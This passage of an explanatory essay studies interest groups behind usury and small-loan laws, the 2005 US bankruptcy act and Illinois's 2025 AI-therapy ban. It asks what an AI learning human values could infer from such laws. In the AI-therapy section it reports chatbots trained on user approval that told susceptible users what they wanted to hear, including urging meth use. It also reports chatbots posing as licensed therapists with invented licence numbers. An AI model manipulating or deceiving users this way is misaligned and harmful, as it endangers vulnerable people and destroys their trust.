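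In a state with both a usury law and a small loan law, a licensed lender could charge 42 per cent on a $300 loan but broke the law by charging 12 per cent on $301. The usury law implies that a poor family paying 42 per cent has made a mistake from which the state should save it, whereas the small loan law implies that the family may be choosing sensibly if it knows the price. Many legislators found the small loan exemption offensive because it let lenders charge the poor far more than the rich. Fiorello LaGuardia, then a congressman, called it an "inhuman, unconscionable, thieving proposition".

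Much of the disagreement was about facts. The ceiling protected a family that was refused a loan at 42 per cent if the family then borrowed from a relative or put off the purchase, but harmed it if the family went to a lender charging 400 per cent. Neither statute contains evidence about which happened more often.

### Where the law passed

Carruthers and colleagues modelled when, if ever, each of the 48 states passed the law between 1906 and 1930. Urban states acted sooner, which fits the foundation's view that illegal lending was worst in cities. States where large firms dominated manufacturing also tended to act sooner, though that estimate is imprecise. Illegal lenders liked the employees of large firms because they had steady wages and a personnel department that could deduct loan payments. Employers disliked making these deductions. During the 1927 campaign in Missouri, the foundation's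 Leon Henderson reported help from railway unions, the state labour federation and a lawyer for the railways and Kansas City's streetcar lines.

This is some evidence that states passed the law where borrowers needed it. But licensed lenders also expected to find most of their customers in cities, so the model cannot separate the effect of borrowers' needs from that of the business lenders expected. The foundation's influence is equally hard to isolate. Its staff visited 55 per cent of the adopting states in the year the law passed, but they chose states where they expected to win. About half of the states they visited did not pass the law for at least two years.

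Neither party control nor a state's record of passing other reforms of the period made a difference. Banking may have mattered a little, since states with larger state-chartered banks tended to act later. Carruthers and colleagues suggest that these banks valued usury laws because the laws limited what rivals could offer savers, but they found no record of the banks lobbying. Farmers in Nebraska and elsewhere opposed the law because they feared it would raise the cost of bank loans.

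The foundation hoped that its law would spread from one state to its neighbours, as occupational licences often had, but sharing a border with an adopting state had no clear effect. Adoption by states of similar size or political character seemed to make a state less likely to follow, perhaps because opponents organised once they saw the law pass in a state like their own. This negative effect disappears, however, when the model allows for unmeasured differences between states. Still, the 34 states that adopted the law seem to have copied one another less than states did with licensing laws, although one office in New York had drafted the text and helped to campaign for it in many of them.

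The main opponents of the Uniform Small Loan Law were the lenders it would put out of business. Some of them posed as concerned citizens shocked by the law's 42 per cent rate. In the 1920s, a supporter of a low ceiling could be a churchgoer who thought high interest was wicked or a loan shark charging ten times the proposed rate.

### The contract with the lenders

Some of the foundation's allies also came from the loan business. In 1914 a group of small lenders formed a trade association, later called the American Association of Personal Finance Companies. They wanted a legal rate at which they could make money, and they wanted people to stop calling them loan sharks. The association soon began promoting bills of its own. In 1915 it pressed Ham into publicly endorsing a Pennsylvania bill that allowed fees, which Ham thought lenders would use to cheat.

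To avoid further defeats of this kind, Ham negotiated with the association in 1916. He wanted a limit of 3 per cent a month with no fees, and the lenders wanted 3 per cent plus fees. After three days they agreed on 3.5 per cent without fees. The foundation's staff later publicly described this rate as "scientific" and the result of "thorough study".

Anderson and colleagues argue that the foundation soon had more power than the lenders' association. This claim is unusual, because most research on experts and industry finds that industry dominates. They support it with letters and contracts from the foundation's archives. The 1916 agreement required each side to consult the other before introducing or changing a bill. The foundation often ignored this requirement, but when some lenders introduced a bill in Virginia in 1918 without consulting the foundation, the association had to forbid its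 members to do so again. A 1919 agreement gave the foundation the sole right to decide when to campaign in each state.

The lenders accepted this because they needed the foundation's good name. They told legislators in leaflets that a charity with no stake in the business had drafted the law. In 1924 one of their leaders wrote that "we would have failed in our effort" without the foundation. The foundation was less eager to publicize the connection. When the lenders printed the agreement in their trade journal in 1917, Ham complained that it encouraged people to think that moneylenders had written the bill.

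The Russell Sage Foundation had less success with two other groups. Clarence Hodson, who owned one of the largest chains of loan offices, founded a Legal Reform Bureau to promote a bill more favourable to lenders. He signed the 1919 agreement and broke it within months. The other group promoted credit unions, cooperatives that lend their members' savings at lower rates. Its organiser, Roy Bergengren, mocked the foundation as the "42 percent foundation". The foundation had little influence over either man because Bergengren already had a good reputation and Hodson did not care enough about having one. Anderson and colleagues conclude that experts can control an industry when it lacks public trust, needs that trust to reach its goals, and thinks the experts can supply it.

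Their evidence is strong on who ran the campaign and weaker on who shaped the law. The 1919 agreement still gave the lenders an equal say in any significant change to the text, and the 1916 rate was higher than Ham had wanted. The foundation also needed the lenders. When Hodson kept interfering, the foundation's director warned the association that the foundation might have to give up trying to get laws passed. The lenders could accept a junior role in the campaign because its main result was to make their business legal.

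Lenders also benefited from the law. Nugent and a co-author later wrote that lenders' rates of profit fell under regulation, but the business paid better than they had expected because losses and costs fell and better borrowers applied. Inefficient lenders could not survive at any capped rate, but large chains such as Household Finance could, and they raised money on the stock market to expand. Lenders and reformers wrote the bill together, unlike the bootleggers and Baptists in Yandle's example, who never need to meet.

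### New Jersey cuts the rate

The foundation's case depended on the claim that honest lenders would leave if the legal rate was too low. New Jersey unintentionally tested this claim. In 1929 its legislature decided that small lenders were making too much money and cut their limit from 3 per cent a month to 1.5 per cent, starting in February 1930. The limit rose to 2.5 per cent in April 1932.

Anderson and Jaremski (2025), in *Interest Rate Caps and Bank Loan Supply*, tracked every licensed lender in the state. The number of lenders fell from 419 in 1929 to 117 in 1931, and the value of their loans fell from $20.5 million to $5.4 million. The lenders that had charged the most were the most likely to close. Lending recovered to $10.1 million by 1935, but the closed lenders did not reopen, so the survivors faced much less competition.

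The Depression began at almost the same time as New Jersey's cut in its interest-rate ceiling, so Anderson and Jaremski compared the state's small lenders with its commercial banks, which the cut did not affect. Bank lending also fell, more slowly at first, but it kept falling after 1932 while small lending recovered. Banks did not take over the business that small lenders lost. They are an imperfect comparison because they made larger loans to better-off people. However, small lenders in New York, where the ceiling did not change, more than tripled their loans between 1929 and 1931, so it is hard to blame the collapse of small lending in New Jersey on a lack of borrowers.

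The study confirms that 1.5 per cent a month was too low for most lenders, but not that they needed 3.5 per cent. The legislature's complaint about profits had some basis, since the lenders had been earning a return on equity of about 21 per cent before the cut. A smaller cut might have lowered prices without closing so many offices.

It is harder to say whether borrowers were better or worse off. According to a 1929 survey published by the state's lenders' association, the average loan was about $170 and almost half of the borrowers were manual workers. About 30 per cent of loans paid for current expenses and another 30 per cent paid off other debts. Losing a loan for food or medicine is a serious harm, but losing one that would have replaced an old debt with a new one might be a harm or a relief. Anderson and Jaremski have no data on what the borrowers did instead, including how many went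 to illegal lenders.

Recent studies of rate caps suggest that their effects depend on the market. In Chile, Cuesta and Sepúlveda (2019) found that a lower cap reduced interest rates but also cut the number of loans by 19 per cent in the part of the market it covered, and left lenders with safer customers. *The Distributional Effects of Lending Rate Caps* (Burga, Céspedes and colleagues, 2024) examined a cap on small business loans in Peru. It found that in places with few competing banks, the banks most affected dropped risky borrowers but took on safe and new firms, with a net positive effect on credit. A lender with little competition may charge well above its costs, so a cap can lower the price without making the loan unprofitable.

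### What an advocacy group wants

The Russell Sage Foundation was an interest group, although it owned no loan offices and made no money from the 42 per cent rate. It wanted influence over credit policy and a reputation as the leading authority on the subject, and each helped it gain the other. Its staff also believed in their cause, and their careers depended partly on its success.

An advocacy group that lives on donations has a reason to describe its problem as urgent and unsolved. The Russell Sage Foundation was free of this pressure because it had an endowment from a rich widow, Margaret Olivia Sage. The endowment also overcame the obstacle that Olson described, since it paid for a national campaign that small borrowers were never likely to fund themselves. But borrowers who disagreed with the foundation could not vote out its directors or withhold dues, so its support for a law is only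 indirect evidence of what borrowers wanted.

The foundation's dealings with the credit unions show how a group can become attached to its own remedy. In 1923 lenders in Illinois helped to defeat a credit union bill. The foundation rightly told them to withdraw their opposition, since credit unions charged less. But it then asked Bergengren to submit his future bills for the lenders' approval, and it tried to discourage magazine articles that attacked the 42 per cent rate. Its staff had a respectable reason for preferring their own law, because credit unions grew up around large workplaces and seldom reached the unemployed. Even so, they were engaged in advocacy when they tried to manage public criticism of a law they had negotiated with the industry.

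Checking whether research came before a recommendation can help to separate a group's expertise from its advocacy. Several years before the model law existed, Ham and Wassam concluded that low ceilings drove out honest lenders, but the foundation called its rate scientific even though it had come from a negotiation. Private letters can also help. In his, Nugent accepted that a $100 loan cost about as much to advertise as a $300 loan, so a single rate made larger borrowers subsidise smaller ones. The foundation still opposed varying the rate by loan size for many years because it thought a single rate was easier to understand.

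Ham gave up on charitable lenders when they failed to change the market, and in 1934 the foundation proposed higher rates for the smallest loans after studying lenders' costs. Both changes were responses to results, which is a good sign, but the second is less impressive because it suited the lenders and companies such as Household Finance had supplied much of the data. New Jersey's experience is better evidence, since it independently confirms the claim that a very low limit drives lenders out.

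The largest gap in the evidence concerns the borrowers. The foundation surveyed them systematically only once, for a 1930 book on ten thousand small loans, and according to Carruthers and colleagues the book admitted that the data were not much use. Nobody followed borrowers over time to see whether those who paid 42 per cent were glad of the loan a year later. A value learner could therefore trust the foundation's finding that hidden charges misled people, since many cases of fraud support it, but would have much less reason to infer that a clearly priced loan at 42 per cent was usually a good choice.

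In 2007 the federal government capped loans to military personnel at 36 per cent a year, and a bill before Congress in 2026 would apply the same cap to everyone. NASCUS's *The Unintended Effects of Interest Rate Caps* (2026) traces this standard to the Uniform Small Loan Law and the limits of 36 to 42 per cent that states adopted under its influence. Reformers now propose 36 per cent as the most that any lender should charge, but earlier reformers defended rates in this range as the lowest that would keep honest lenders in business. A value learner should be particularly careful with these figures. If it found similar ones in dozens of statutes, it might take them for a widely shared judgement about when borrowing becomes a mistake, although the 42 per cent figure came from three days of bargaining in 1916.

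## The 2005 Bankruptcy Abuse Prevention and Consumer Protection Act

Bankruptcy law lets a court cancel, or discharge, some of the debts of a family that cannot repay. This protects people who fell ill or lost a job as well as people who borrowed foolishly. The Bankruptcy Abuse Prevention and Consumer Protection Act of 2005 made this protection more expensive and harder to get. Banks and card issuers had campaigned for the change for eight years. They argued that it would help consumers too, because honest borrowers were paying for other people's unpaid debts.

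### What changed for a household in debt

Before the act, most people could choose between two kinds of bankruptcy, named after chapters of the federal code. Under Chapter 7, a household gave up any property above certain exempt amounts, and the court discharged most of its debts without taking any of its future income. Under Chapter 13, a household kept its property and repaid part of its debts over several years. Chapter 7 was usually the better choice for a family that owned little.

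The act introduced a means test for Chapter 7, which first compares a household's average income over the previous six months with the state median for a household of its size. Households at or below the median pass. The others subtract standard living expenses, mortgage and car payments, and certain other costs. The court must then presume abuse if five years of the remaining income would reach a threshold, which the Congressional Research Service's *The "Bankruptcy Abuse Prevention and Consumer Protection Act of 2005"* (2005) gives as a quarter of most unsecured debts, but never less than $6,000 or more than $10,000.

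Suppose a family with an income above the median owes $30,000 on credit cards. A quarter of that debt is $7,500, or $125 a month over five years, so the family fails the test if it has $125 or more left each month. Unless it can show special circumstances, such as a serious illness, it must repay part of its debts under Chapter 13 or do without bankruptcy.

Chapter 13 also became more demanding. Debtors had proposed their own repayment plans and had no reason to offer more than their creditors would get under Chapter 7. Families with above-median incomes now had to spend five years paying creditors whatever income remained after allowances for living costs.

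The means test affected only a minority of filers, but other changes affected everyone who filed. Debtors had to get credit counselling within the 180 days before filing and take a money management course before the court would discharge their debts. Court fees rose, and lawyers charged more because the act made them responsible for errors in their clients' papers. *The Economic Consequences of Bankruptcy Reform* (Gross, Kluender and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average cost of a Chapter 7 case rose from $868 before the act to $1,309 after it, and that of a Chapter 13 case from $2,260 to $2,861.

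### Provisions for debtors and for creditors

The act contained some real protections for consumers, along with many for lenders and a few for other people.

| Provision | Who mainly gained |
|---|---|
| Means test and stricter repayment plans | Lenders without collateral, such as card issuers |
| Presumption that debtors must still repay cash advances above $750 taken in the 70 days before filing | Card issuers |
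| No reduction of a loan to the car's current value if the debtor bought it within two and a half years of filing | Car lenders |
| First priority for child support and similar payments | Debtors' children and former spouses |
| Protection for up to $1 million in retirement accounts | Debtors with savings |
| Loss of up to 20 per cent of a claim for creditors who unreasonably refuse a counselling agency's repayment plan | Debtors able to repay most of what they owe |
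| Warnings about temporary low rates and slow repayment | Card users |

The last two provisions were weaker than they look. A creditor risked the 20 per cent penalty only if the plan would have repaid at least 60 per cent of the debt, and the debtor had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the refusal was unreasonable. The repayment warnings used hypothetical balances, and customers had to telephone for an estimate based on their own. Mann (2006), in *Bankruptcy Reform and the "Sweat Box" of Credit Card Debt*, thought the new disclosures would probably be useless or even counterproductive.

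The Consumer Federation of America (2005) complained that the bill did nothing to restrict reckless or predatory lending. House leaders refused to consider floor amendments that would have limited lenders' fees and expanded disclosure, as Democracy Now! reported at the time.

### Eight years in Congress

In 1994 Congress set up a nine-member commission to review bankruptcy law, and said it was broadly satisfied with the rules for consumers. *Regulating Bankruptcy* (Dickerson, 2006) describes how lenders lobbied the commission for a means test. The commission rejected the idea in its 1997 report, but four members dissented. Annual filings had risen from about 288,000 in 1980 to 1.35 million, and the dissenters thought that bankruptcy had become too easy and had lost its stigma.

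Lenders then turned to Congress, where their supporters had introduced a bill before the commission filed its report. A lawyer for a group of creditors reportedly wrote the text on which the later bills were based. The lenders' coalition included the American Bankers Association, Visa, MasterCard and the National Retail Federation.

Dickerson points out that lobbyists draft bills on many subjects. The lack of organised opposition from debtors was more unusual. Like the future workers who bear much of the cost of licensing, people who will later go bankrupt cannot easily organise because they do not yet know they will be affected. People who have already been through bankruptcy are often ashamed of it, and few people deep in debt can pay for a lobbyist. Almost all bankruptcy professors at major law schools and the national organisation of bankruptcy judges opposed the bill, but they had little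 influence.

The bill usually passed easily when it came to a vote. In 1998 the House approved a version by 306 to 118 and the Senate by 97 to 1. President Clinton blocked another version in 2000 by leaving it unsigned. In 2005 the Senate passed the final act by 74 to 25 and the House by 302 to 126.

The cost of the campaign is uncertain. Mann assumed about $100 million for a decade of lobbying, but he did so for a rough calculation and did not take the figure from disclosure records. There is better evidence on what the money achieved. *Bankruptcy "Reform" in Congress* (Nunez and Rosenthal 2004) uses campaign contributions to measure pressure from interest groups, and estimates that this pressure directly changed about 15 House votes on earlier bills, too few to change the result because the margins were well over a hundred.

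But Nunez and Rosenthal also concluded that most of the contributions were meant to keep the bill on the agenda. Keeping it there may have mattered more than the votes, because a group that can afford to bring a bill back every year needs to win only once. Colorado's landscape architects got their licence in much the same way.

### Why the card issuers did not get the bill they wanted

Dickerson argues that capture by a single industry does not fully explain the act. She was one of the professors who opposed it, so she had no obvious reason to play down the lenders' influence.

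Mann's best evidence is that Congress kept changing the bill in ways that hurt card issuers. Mann traces the means test through seven versions between 1997 and 2005. The first would have applied to households earning as little as three quarters of the median income. Later versions raised that threshold to the median and added deductions for school fees, care of dependants and housing. In 2005 Senator Edward Kennedy, a leading critic of the bill, obtained a further deduction for health and disability insurance. Executives at card companies told Mann that the final test was not the one they had lobbied for and that they did not expect it to bring in much money.

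The influence of other groups explains some of the changes. Legislators did not want to offend women, retired people or veterans, so the act gave priority to child support, protected retirement savings and exempted some disabled veterans from the means test. Car lenders also gained at the expense of card issuers, because a debtor who has to repay all of a $15,000 loan on a car now worth $9,000 has less left for other creditors.

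Ideology mattered too, as many members of Congress thought people had a moral duty to repay their debts. A U.S. House of Representatives report (2005) quoted an academic who called bankruptcy "a conscious decision not to keep one's promises". A dispute over abortion delayed the bill for years. Both chambers passed versions in 2001, but the House rejected the compromise text because of a clause that would have stopped anti-abortion protesters from using bankruptcy to escape certain debts.

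Dickerson concedes that ideology's influence on any particular vote is hard to measure. Speeches about personal responsibility are weak evidence, since a legislator who wanted lenders' money could have given the same speeches. Nunez and Rosenthal's finding that ideology helped to predict votes is more persuasive. Even so, none of these influences reversed the bill's direction. The card issuers lost parts of the means test but kept the higher costs and the paperwork, which deterred many more people from filing.

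### Whether credit became cheaper

Supporters had a respectable economic argument that fewer bankruptcies would mean lower interest rates. A card issuer that expects some customers to go bankrupt must charge the others enough to cover its losses. If those losses fall, competition should push rates down. President Bush said the act would give Americans "greater access to credit", especially those on lower incomes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bankruptcy Requirements to Get Tougher*.

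Supporters also claimed that bankruptcies cost every American family about $400 a year. Dividing $40 billion of annual losses among 100 million households gives roughly this figure. This treats the whole loss as money families would get back, which would happen only if bankrupts repaid everything and lenders passed on all the savings. According to Dickerson, the head of the research firm behind the claim admitted that one of the figures used to calculate it was a rough estimate.

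*The Effect of BAPCPA on Credit Card Industry Profits and Prices* (Simkovic 2009) compared the card industry before and after the act. Losses fell from 4.64 per cent of loans in 2005 to 3.95 per cent in 2007, and annual pre-tax profits rose from $30.6 billion to $40.3 billion. But the average rate on a standard card rose from 17.7 to 19.1 per cent between April 2005 and December 2007, late fees rose by 5 per cent, and over-limit fees by 17 per cent. Simkovic concluded that the act had enriched card companies at their customers' expense.

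Gross and colleagues reached a different conclusion by comparing borrowers with different credit scores. People with high scores seldom went bankrupt, so the act hardly changed the risk of lending to them. The share of subprime borrowers (those with low scores) who filed for bankruptcy within a year fell by about 1.75 percentage points. If lenders passed on their savings, the interest rates they offered subprime borrowers should have fallen relative to the rates they offered everyone else.

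Gross and colleagues tested this on about 380,000 credit card offers mailed to households between 2004 and 2007. The interest rate offered fell by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points for each percentage-point fall in bankruptcy risk. This implies that rates for subprime borrowers as a whole were about 1.3 to 1.6 points lower than they would otherwise have been. The relative fall began soon after President Bush signed the act and before its main provisions took effect, which is consistent with lenders anticipating the change.

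The two studies disagree mainly because Simkovic had no comparison group. Suppose rising costs would have added two percentage points to every credit card rate, and the act lowered risky borrowers' rates by 1.5 points. Safe borrowers would then pay two points more and risky borrowers half a point more. A study of average rates would find that credit became more expensive after the act, even though the act itself had made it cheaper.

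Other factors probably affected card rates and fees around the time the act passed. The Federal Reserve was raising short-term interest rates, which card rates often follow. But Simkovic adjusted for changes in lenders' borrowing costs using the five-year government bond yield, which fell slightly over the period. The fees in Simkovic's data had also been rising for years before 2005, and Gross and colleagues found that the act had no measurable effect on late fees.

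The comparison by credit score is therefore much better evidence about prices, but it cannot detect a change that affected all borrowers equally. It also measures the rates lenders offered, which may differ from what customers paid. The boom in subprime lending could also have lowered rates for risky borrowers. However, the result held when Gross and colleagues allowed subprime and other rates to follow separate trends, and it shrank only somewhat when they left out 2007.

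Simkovic's finding on profits may still be partly right. Gross and colleagues calculated that in a perfectly competitive market, interest rates would fall by 0.8 to 1.13 points for each one-point fall in bankruptcy risk. Their estimates of the actual fall are at or below the bottom of that range, so card issuers may have kept some of the gain.

The evidence gives less support to the promise that the average family would save money. About 0.3 per cent of borrowers with good credit went bankrupt each year. Even if the act had eliminated that risk, the estimates imply that these borrowers would have saved no more than about $14 a year on a $5,000 balance. A subprime borrower with the same balance would have saved roughly $63 to $79. Cheaper credit therefore mainly benefited risky borrowers who never needed bankruptcy, rather than the typical responsible family in the advertisements.

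### What lenders gain from delay

Mann offers a different account of why card issuers wanted the act. A mortgage lender does best when borrowers stay solvent and repay on time. A card issuer can earn more from a customer who is struggling but still paying, because she pays high interest and late fees and finds it hard to move her debt to a rival. Mann calls the time a customer spends in this position the "sweat box".

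In one of Mann's examples, a borrower owes $2,000 and makes only the minimum payments, while the lender raises the interest rate in steps from 18 to 30 per cent and adds late fees. After 25 months she still owes $1,270, but the lender, whose funding costs 3 per cent a year, has already recovered the whole loan and the cost of funding it. Every further payment is profit before administrative costs, so the lender gains from a law that leads her to wait another six months before filing, even if she eventually goes bankrupt.

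This would explain why lenders supported higher court fees, which go to the government and leave a bankrupt with less to pay creditors, and why they kept backing a means test that they expected to yield little. But Mann acknowledges that the argument depends on borrowers paying almost until they file. Card executives told him that about 20 per cent of filers were up to date with their payments at that point. Some of the rest were presumably still paying something.

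Mann also expected the act to postpone bankruptcies more than it prevented them. Filings rose from 113,000 in the first quarter of 2006 to 218,000 in the last quarter of 2007, but were still little more than half the usual quarterly number in 2004. Some of the shortfall arose because people had rushed to file before the rules changed, including more than 400,000 households in the final week. After allowing for this rush, Gross and colleagues estimated that the act had prevented about a million filings by the end of 2007. Some of the people who didn't file in that period may have filed later, but many seem to have gone without bankruptcy for years.

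Mann's account is compatible with cheaper credit. Lenders would have had little reason to cut rates for risky borrowers unless they expected people who stayed out of bankruptcy to repay much of their debt. The extra payments they collected from borrowers in the "sweat box" may therefore have funded some of the lower rates.

### Whether the filers had been making a mistake

The act was based on the view that many bankruptcies were unnecessary. Supporters said that people who could repay their debts were using Chapter 7 as a convenience, and Senator Charles Grassley accused lawyers of pushing unsophisticated clients into it. If they were right, an AI system that learns human values could treat many filings from before the act as abuse or the result of bad advice.

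Joseph Rubin, who helped negotiate the bill for the House, argued in *Ten Years On, Bankruptcy Reform Proves a Bipartisan Triumph* (American Banker, 2015) that the act had made bankruptcy a last resort again. He pointed out that filings now rose in recessions and fell in recoveries, and that nobody had introduced a bill to repeal the changes. The pattern of filings gives his argument some support, since filings before the act had risen even when the economy was growing. The lack of a repeal bill is much weaker evidence, since states rarely repeal occupational licensing laws either, and people who would later go bankrupt were no better organised in 2015 than in 2005.

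Some debtors did abuse the old system, and even opponents of the bill gave examples. But most estimates of the share of filers who could have repaid a meaningful amount were between 3 and 10 per cent. If the means test had removed well-off people from bankruptcy, the average income of those who still filed should have fallen. Gross and colleagues found no such fall in three sources of income data.

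Compulsory counselling provided a more direct test of whether most filers were misinformed, because a counsellor should be able to steer people away from bankruptcy if they are choosing it in error. The National Association of Consumer Bankruptcy Attorneys surveyed more than 60,000 people who sought counselling in the first months after the act, and according to American Banker, almost none could repay any debt. The association's members earn their living from bankruptcies, and many people who could choose when to file had done so before the deadline, but the result still does not support the idea that most filers were misinformed.

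The best evidence on who lost protection comes from uninsured Californians who were hospitalized. Gross and colleagues found that a hospital stay raised the chance of filing for bankruptcy within two years by about 1.5 percentage points before the act but only 0.4 points after it, a fall of about 70 per cent. The medical debt sent to collectors was similar in both periods, at about $6,700 per patient before the act and $6,900 after it. The act made relief much harder to obtain for these patients, whose bills were for medical care rather than luxuries.

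The act both harmed and helped consumers. People who might fall ill lost some of bankruptcy's protection against financial ruin, but risky borrowers paid less interest. Gross and colleagues do not estimate which effect was larger, and a borrower who understood both might reasonably have preferred either the stronger protection or the lower interest.

The words "consumer protection" in the title are therefore weak evidence of whom the act protected. In the margarine and lactation consultant cases, organised producers sought new restrictions on what people could buy or whom they could hire, whereas here lenders lobbied to weaken a protection consumers already had. A value learner that looked for interest-group influence only in laws restricting a consumer's choice of product or seller would miss this kind of lobbying. It might then infer from the higher cost of bankruptcy that debtors had been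 wrong to file.

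## The 2025 Illinois law against AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois made it illegal to offer AI therapy to the public. Social workers had asked for the law, much as other professions have asked for licensing laws, but their competitor was software that cost little and was available at any hour. The software was also so new that legislators had little evidence of how it affected its users.

### What the Act forbids and allows

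The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0054*) bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health, so the ban covers unlicensed people as well as software.

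Licensed therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping notes and tracking progress in anonymised data, but they remain fully responsible for the results. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations and, after a hearing, can fine the violator up to $10,000 for each one.

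The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people who have been through mental illness or addiction, and public self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

Therapists who use AI to help with notes from a recorded or transcribed session must first tell the client in writing what the tool is for and get written consent. A line about AI in a general form does not count. Good evidence supports this rule. An article by Travis Gilly, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that patients' consent to AI note-taking drops from 81.6 to 55.3 per cent when they learn what the tool is, where the audio goes and who is commercially involved. On these figures, about a quarter of patients would agree to a vague request but refuse a specific one, so a signature on a vague form is poor evidence of what a patient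 wants.

### The social workers' bill

State Representative Bob Morgan, the bill's sponsor, began work on it after a group of social workers asked him to look into AI therapy bots, according to Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy*. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers called the bill its own initiative in *IL State Rep. Bob Morgan’s Ban on AI Therapists Secures Bipartisan Support*. The chapter represents more than 20,000 licensed social workers, and the same page lists "grow social work businesses, and protect the profession" among the association's aims.

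The state also acknowledged the profession's interest. In its press release *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the regulator, IDFPR, credited the law to its collaboration with lawmakers and the association. It said the law would protect patients while also "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". Officials rarely announce this benefit of a licensing law so openly, and the Act's purpose clause mentions only the people seeking care. The release does not prove that legislators voted to protect jobs, but it shows that the agency enforcing the Act considered job protection a point in its favour.

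Consumer advocates also supported the law. The Consumer Federation of America's *Illinois Passes Commonsense Controls on Use of AI in Mental Health Care* (2025) urged other states to follow Illinois. The federation had led a coalition of consumer, digital rights, labour and disability groups in a complaint asking regulators in every state to investigate therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The federation doesn't sell therapy, so its support is better evidence of a real problem than the social workers' support. But it filed the complaint in the summer of 2025, probably too late to affect the legislature, which finished its work on 30 May.

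The Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025) records that the bill passed the House 105 to 0 and the Senate 56 to 0, with a final House vote of 112 to 0 and one member voting present. It lists committee votes but no independent study like the one Georgia's review council made of lactation consultants. The unanimous vote may mean that the case for the law was overwhelming, or only that opposing it would have won no support, since people who confide in chatbots are unlikely to form an association or testify at a hearing.

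### The evidence of harm

The regulator's press release gave one example of dangerous advice, in which a therapy chatbot told an invented user recovering from addiction to take "a small hit of meth" to cope with a hard week. The example came from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users and found that the chatbots learned to tell susceptible users what they wanted to hear. The experiment is a serious warning about training chatbots to please people, but it is not evidence that any product on sale had given a patient such advice.

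Morgan also told Marketplace that he had heard "story after story" of chatbots giving bad advice to people with addictions, psychosis or suicidal thoughts. He heard these stories from therapists, who are more likely to see people a chatbot has failed than people it has helped.

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) provided more systematic evidence in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They presented language models and commercial therapy bots with situations that therapists are trained to handle, such as delusions and suicidal thoughts. The models often responded inappropriately and sometimes went along with a delusion. The study used prepared messages and did not follow real patients, so it does not measure how often this danger leads to harm.

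There is better evidence that some chatbots deceived their users. According to the Consumer Federation of America, characters on Character.AI and Meta's platform posed as licensed therapists, invented licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. A user who believed those claims was misled like a shopper who paid for butter and got margarine, so a value learner should not infer from the user's choice a preference for an unlicensed adviser.

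The most serious allegations involve companion apps, which offer friendship or role-play. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis of a similar bill, refers to several young people who killed themselves after allegedly receiving advice on self-harm from an AI companion. Parents have sued, and in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into how companies monitor such harm, according to CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026). These cases are a strong reason to regulate companion apps, but they provide much less evidence about programs that clinicians have designed and tested as treatment.

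### The evidence of benefit

In March 2025, while the bill was before the Illinois House, Heinz and colleagues published *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, which tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. They recruited 210 American adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list.

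Depression scores fell by 6.1 points on average among participants with depression who used Therabot, and by 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. The researchers reported standardised effects of about 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorders, measured after four and eight weeks. These are medium to large by the usual conventions. Participants used the program for more than six hours on average and rated their relationship with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

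The Therabot trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, which is easy to beat because people on it know they are getting nothing. The trial cannot separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from the effect of regular attention, or show how Therabot compares with a therapist. The researchers also excluded people who were actively suicidal or psychotic, the patients legislators were most worried about. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, but a commercial app might not have anyone doing this.

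Still, many people who turn to a chatbot would otherwise get no treatment, so a waiting list is a realistic comparison for them. California's analysis describes another possible advantage, citing a 2014 study in which people who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of disclosing personal information than people who believed a human was operating it. The analysis also describes older apps such as Wysa and Woebot, whose largely scripted replies professionals can check in advance. These apps are unlikely to give a dangerous reply, but they can miss a crisis.

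The evidence of harm and the evidence of benefit therefore mostly concern different products and users. A value learner could reasonably conclude that a companion app served a suicidal teenager badly and that a monitored program like Therabot served an adult with moderate depression well, a distinction the Illinois Act does not draw.

### Which chatbots the ban reaches

Vaile Wright, who directs health care innovation at the American Psychological Association, told Marketplace that bans like Illinois's do not address people who go to ChatGPT or Character.AI for support. The companies state in the fine print that these products are not therapy. The Act's definition is broad enough that a court might still find that a companion app provides a service to "improve" mental health. But a company that makes no therapeutic claims has an obvious defence, and its product could also count as self-help.

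A company that ran a successful trial and truthfully advertised its chatbot as a treatment for depression would break the Illinois law, but one that released an untested companion chatbot with a disclaimer probably would not. A law meant only to reduce risk would be stricter with the untested product. The Illinois law makes more sense as protection for therapists, because a product sold as therapy competes with them most directly.

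A more innocent explanation is that legislatures regulate products called therapy because they start from their power to license mental health professionals. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), the state bans largely rely on this power. Calling a product therapy can also cause harm by itself, since someone who thinks she is already in therapy may put off seeing a therapist.

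Neither explanation accounts for why the Illinois Act gives a good product no way to qualify. A person can obtain a licence by training, but the Act doesn't allow a chatbot to treat anyone, however strong the evidence for it. Morgan seems to have recognised part of this problem. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5003* (2026), which he filed in February, would exempt supervised research at academic medical centres until 2030. In March a House committee sent it to a subcommittee. Rhode Island's later law already exempts research with patients' consent, according to Orrick's *Rhode Island*.

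### Clergy, peers and physicians

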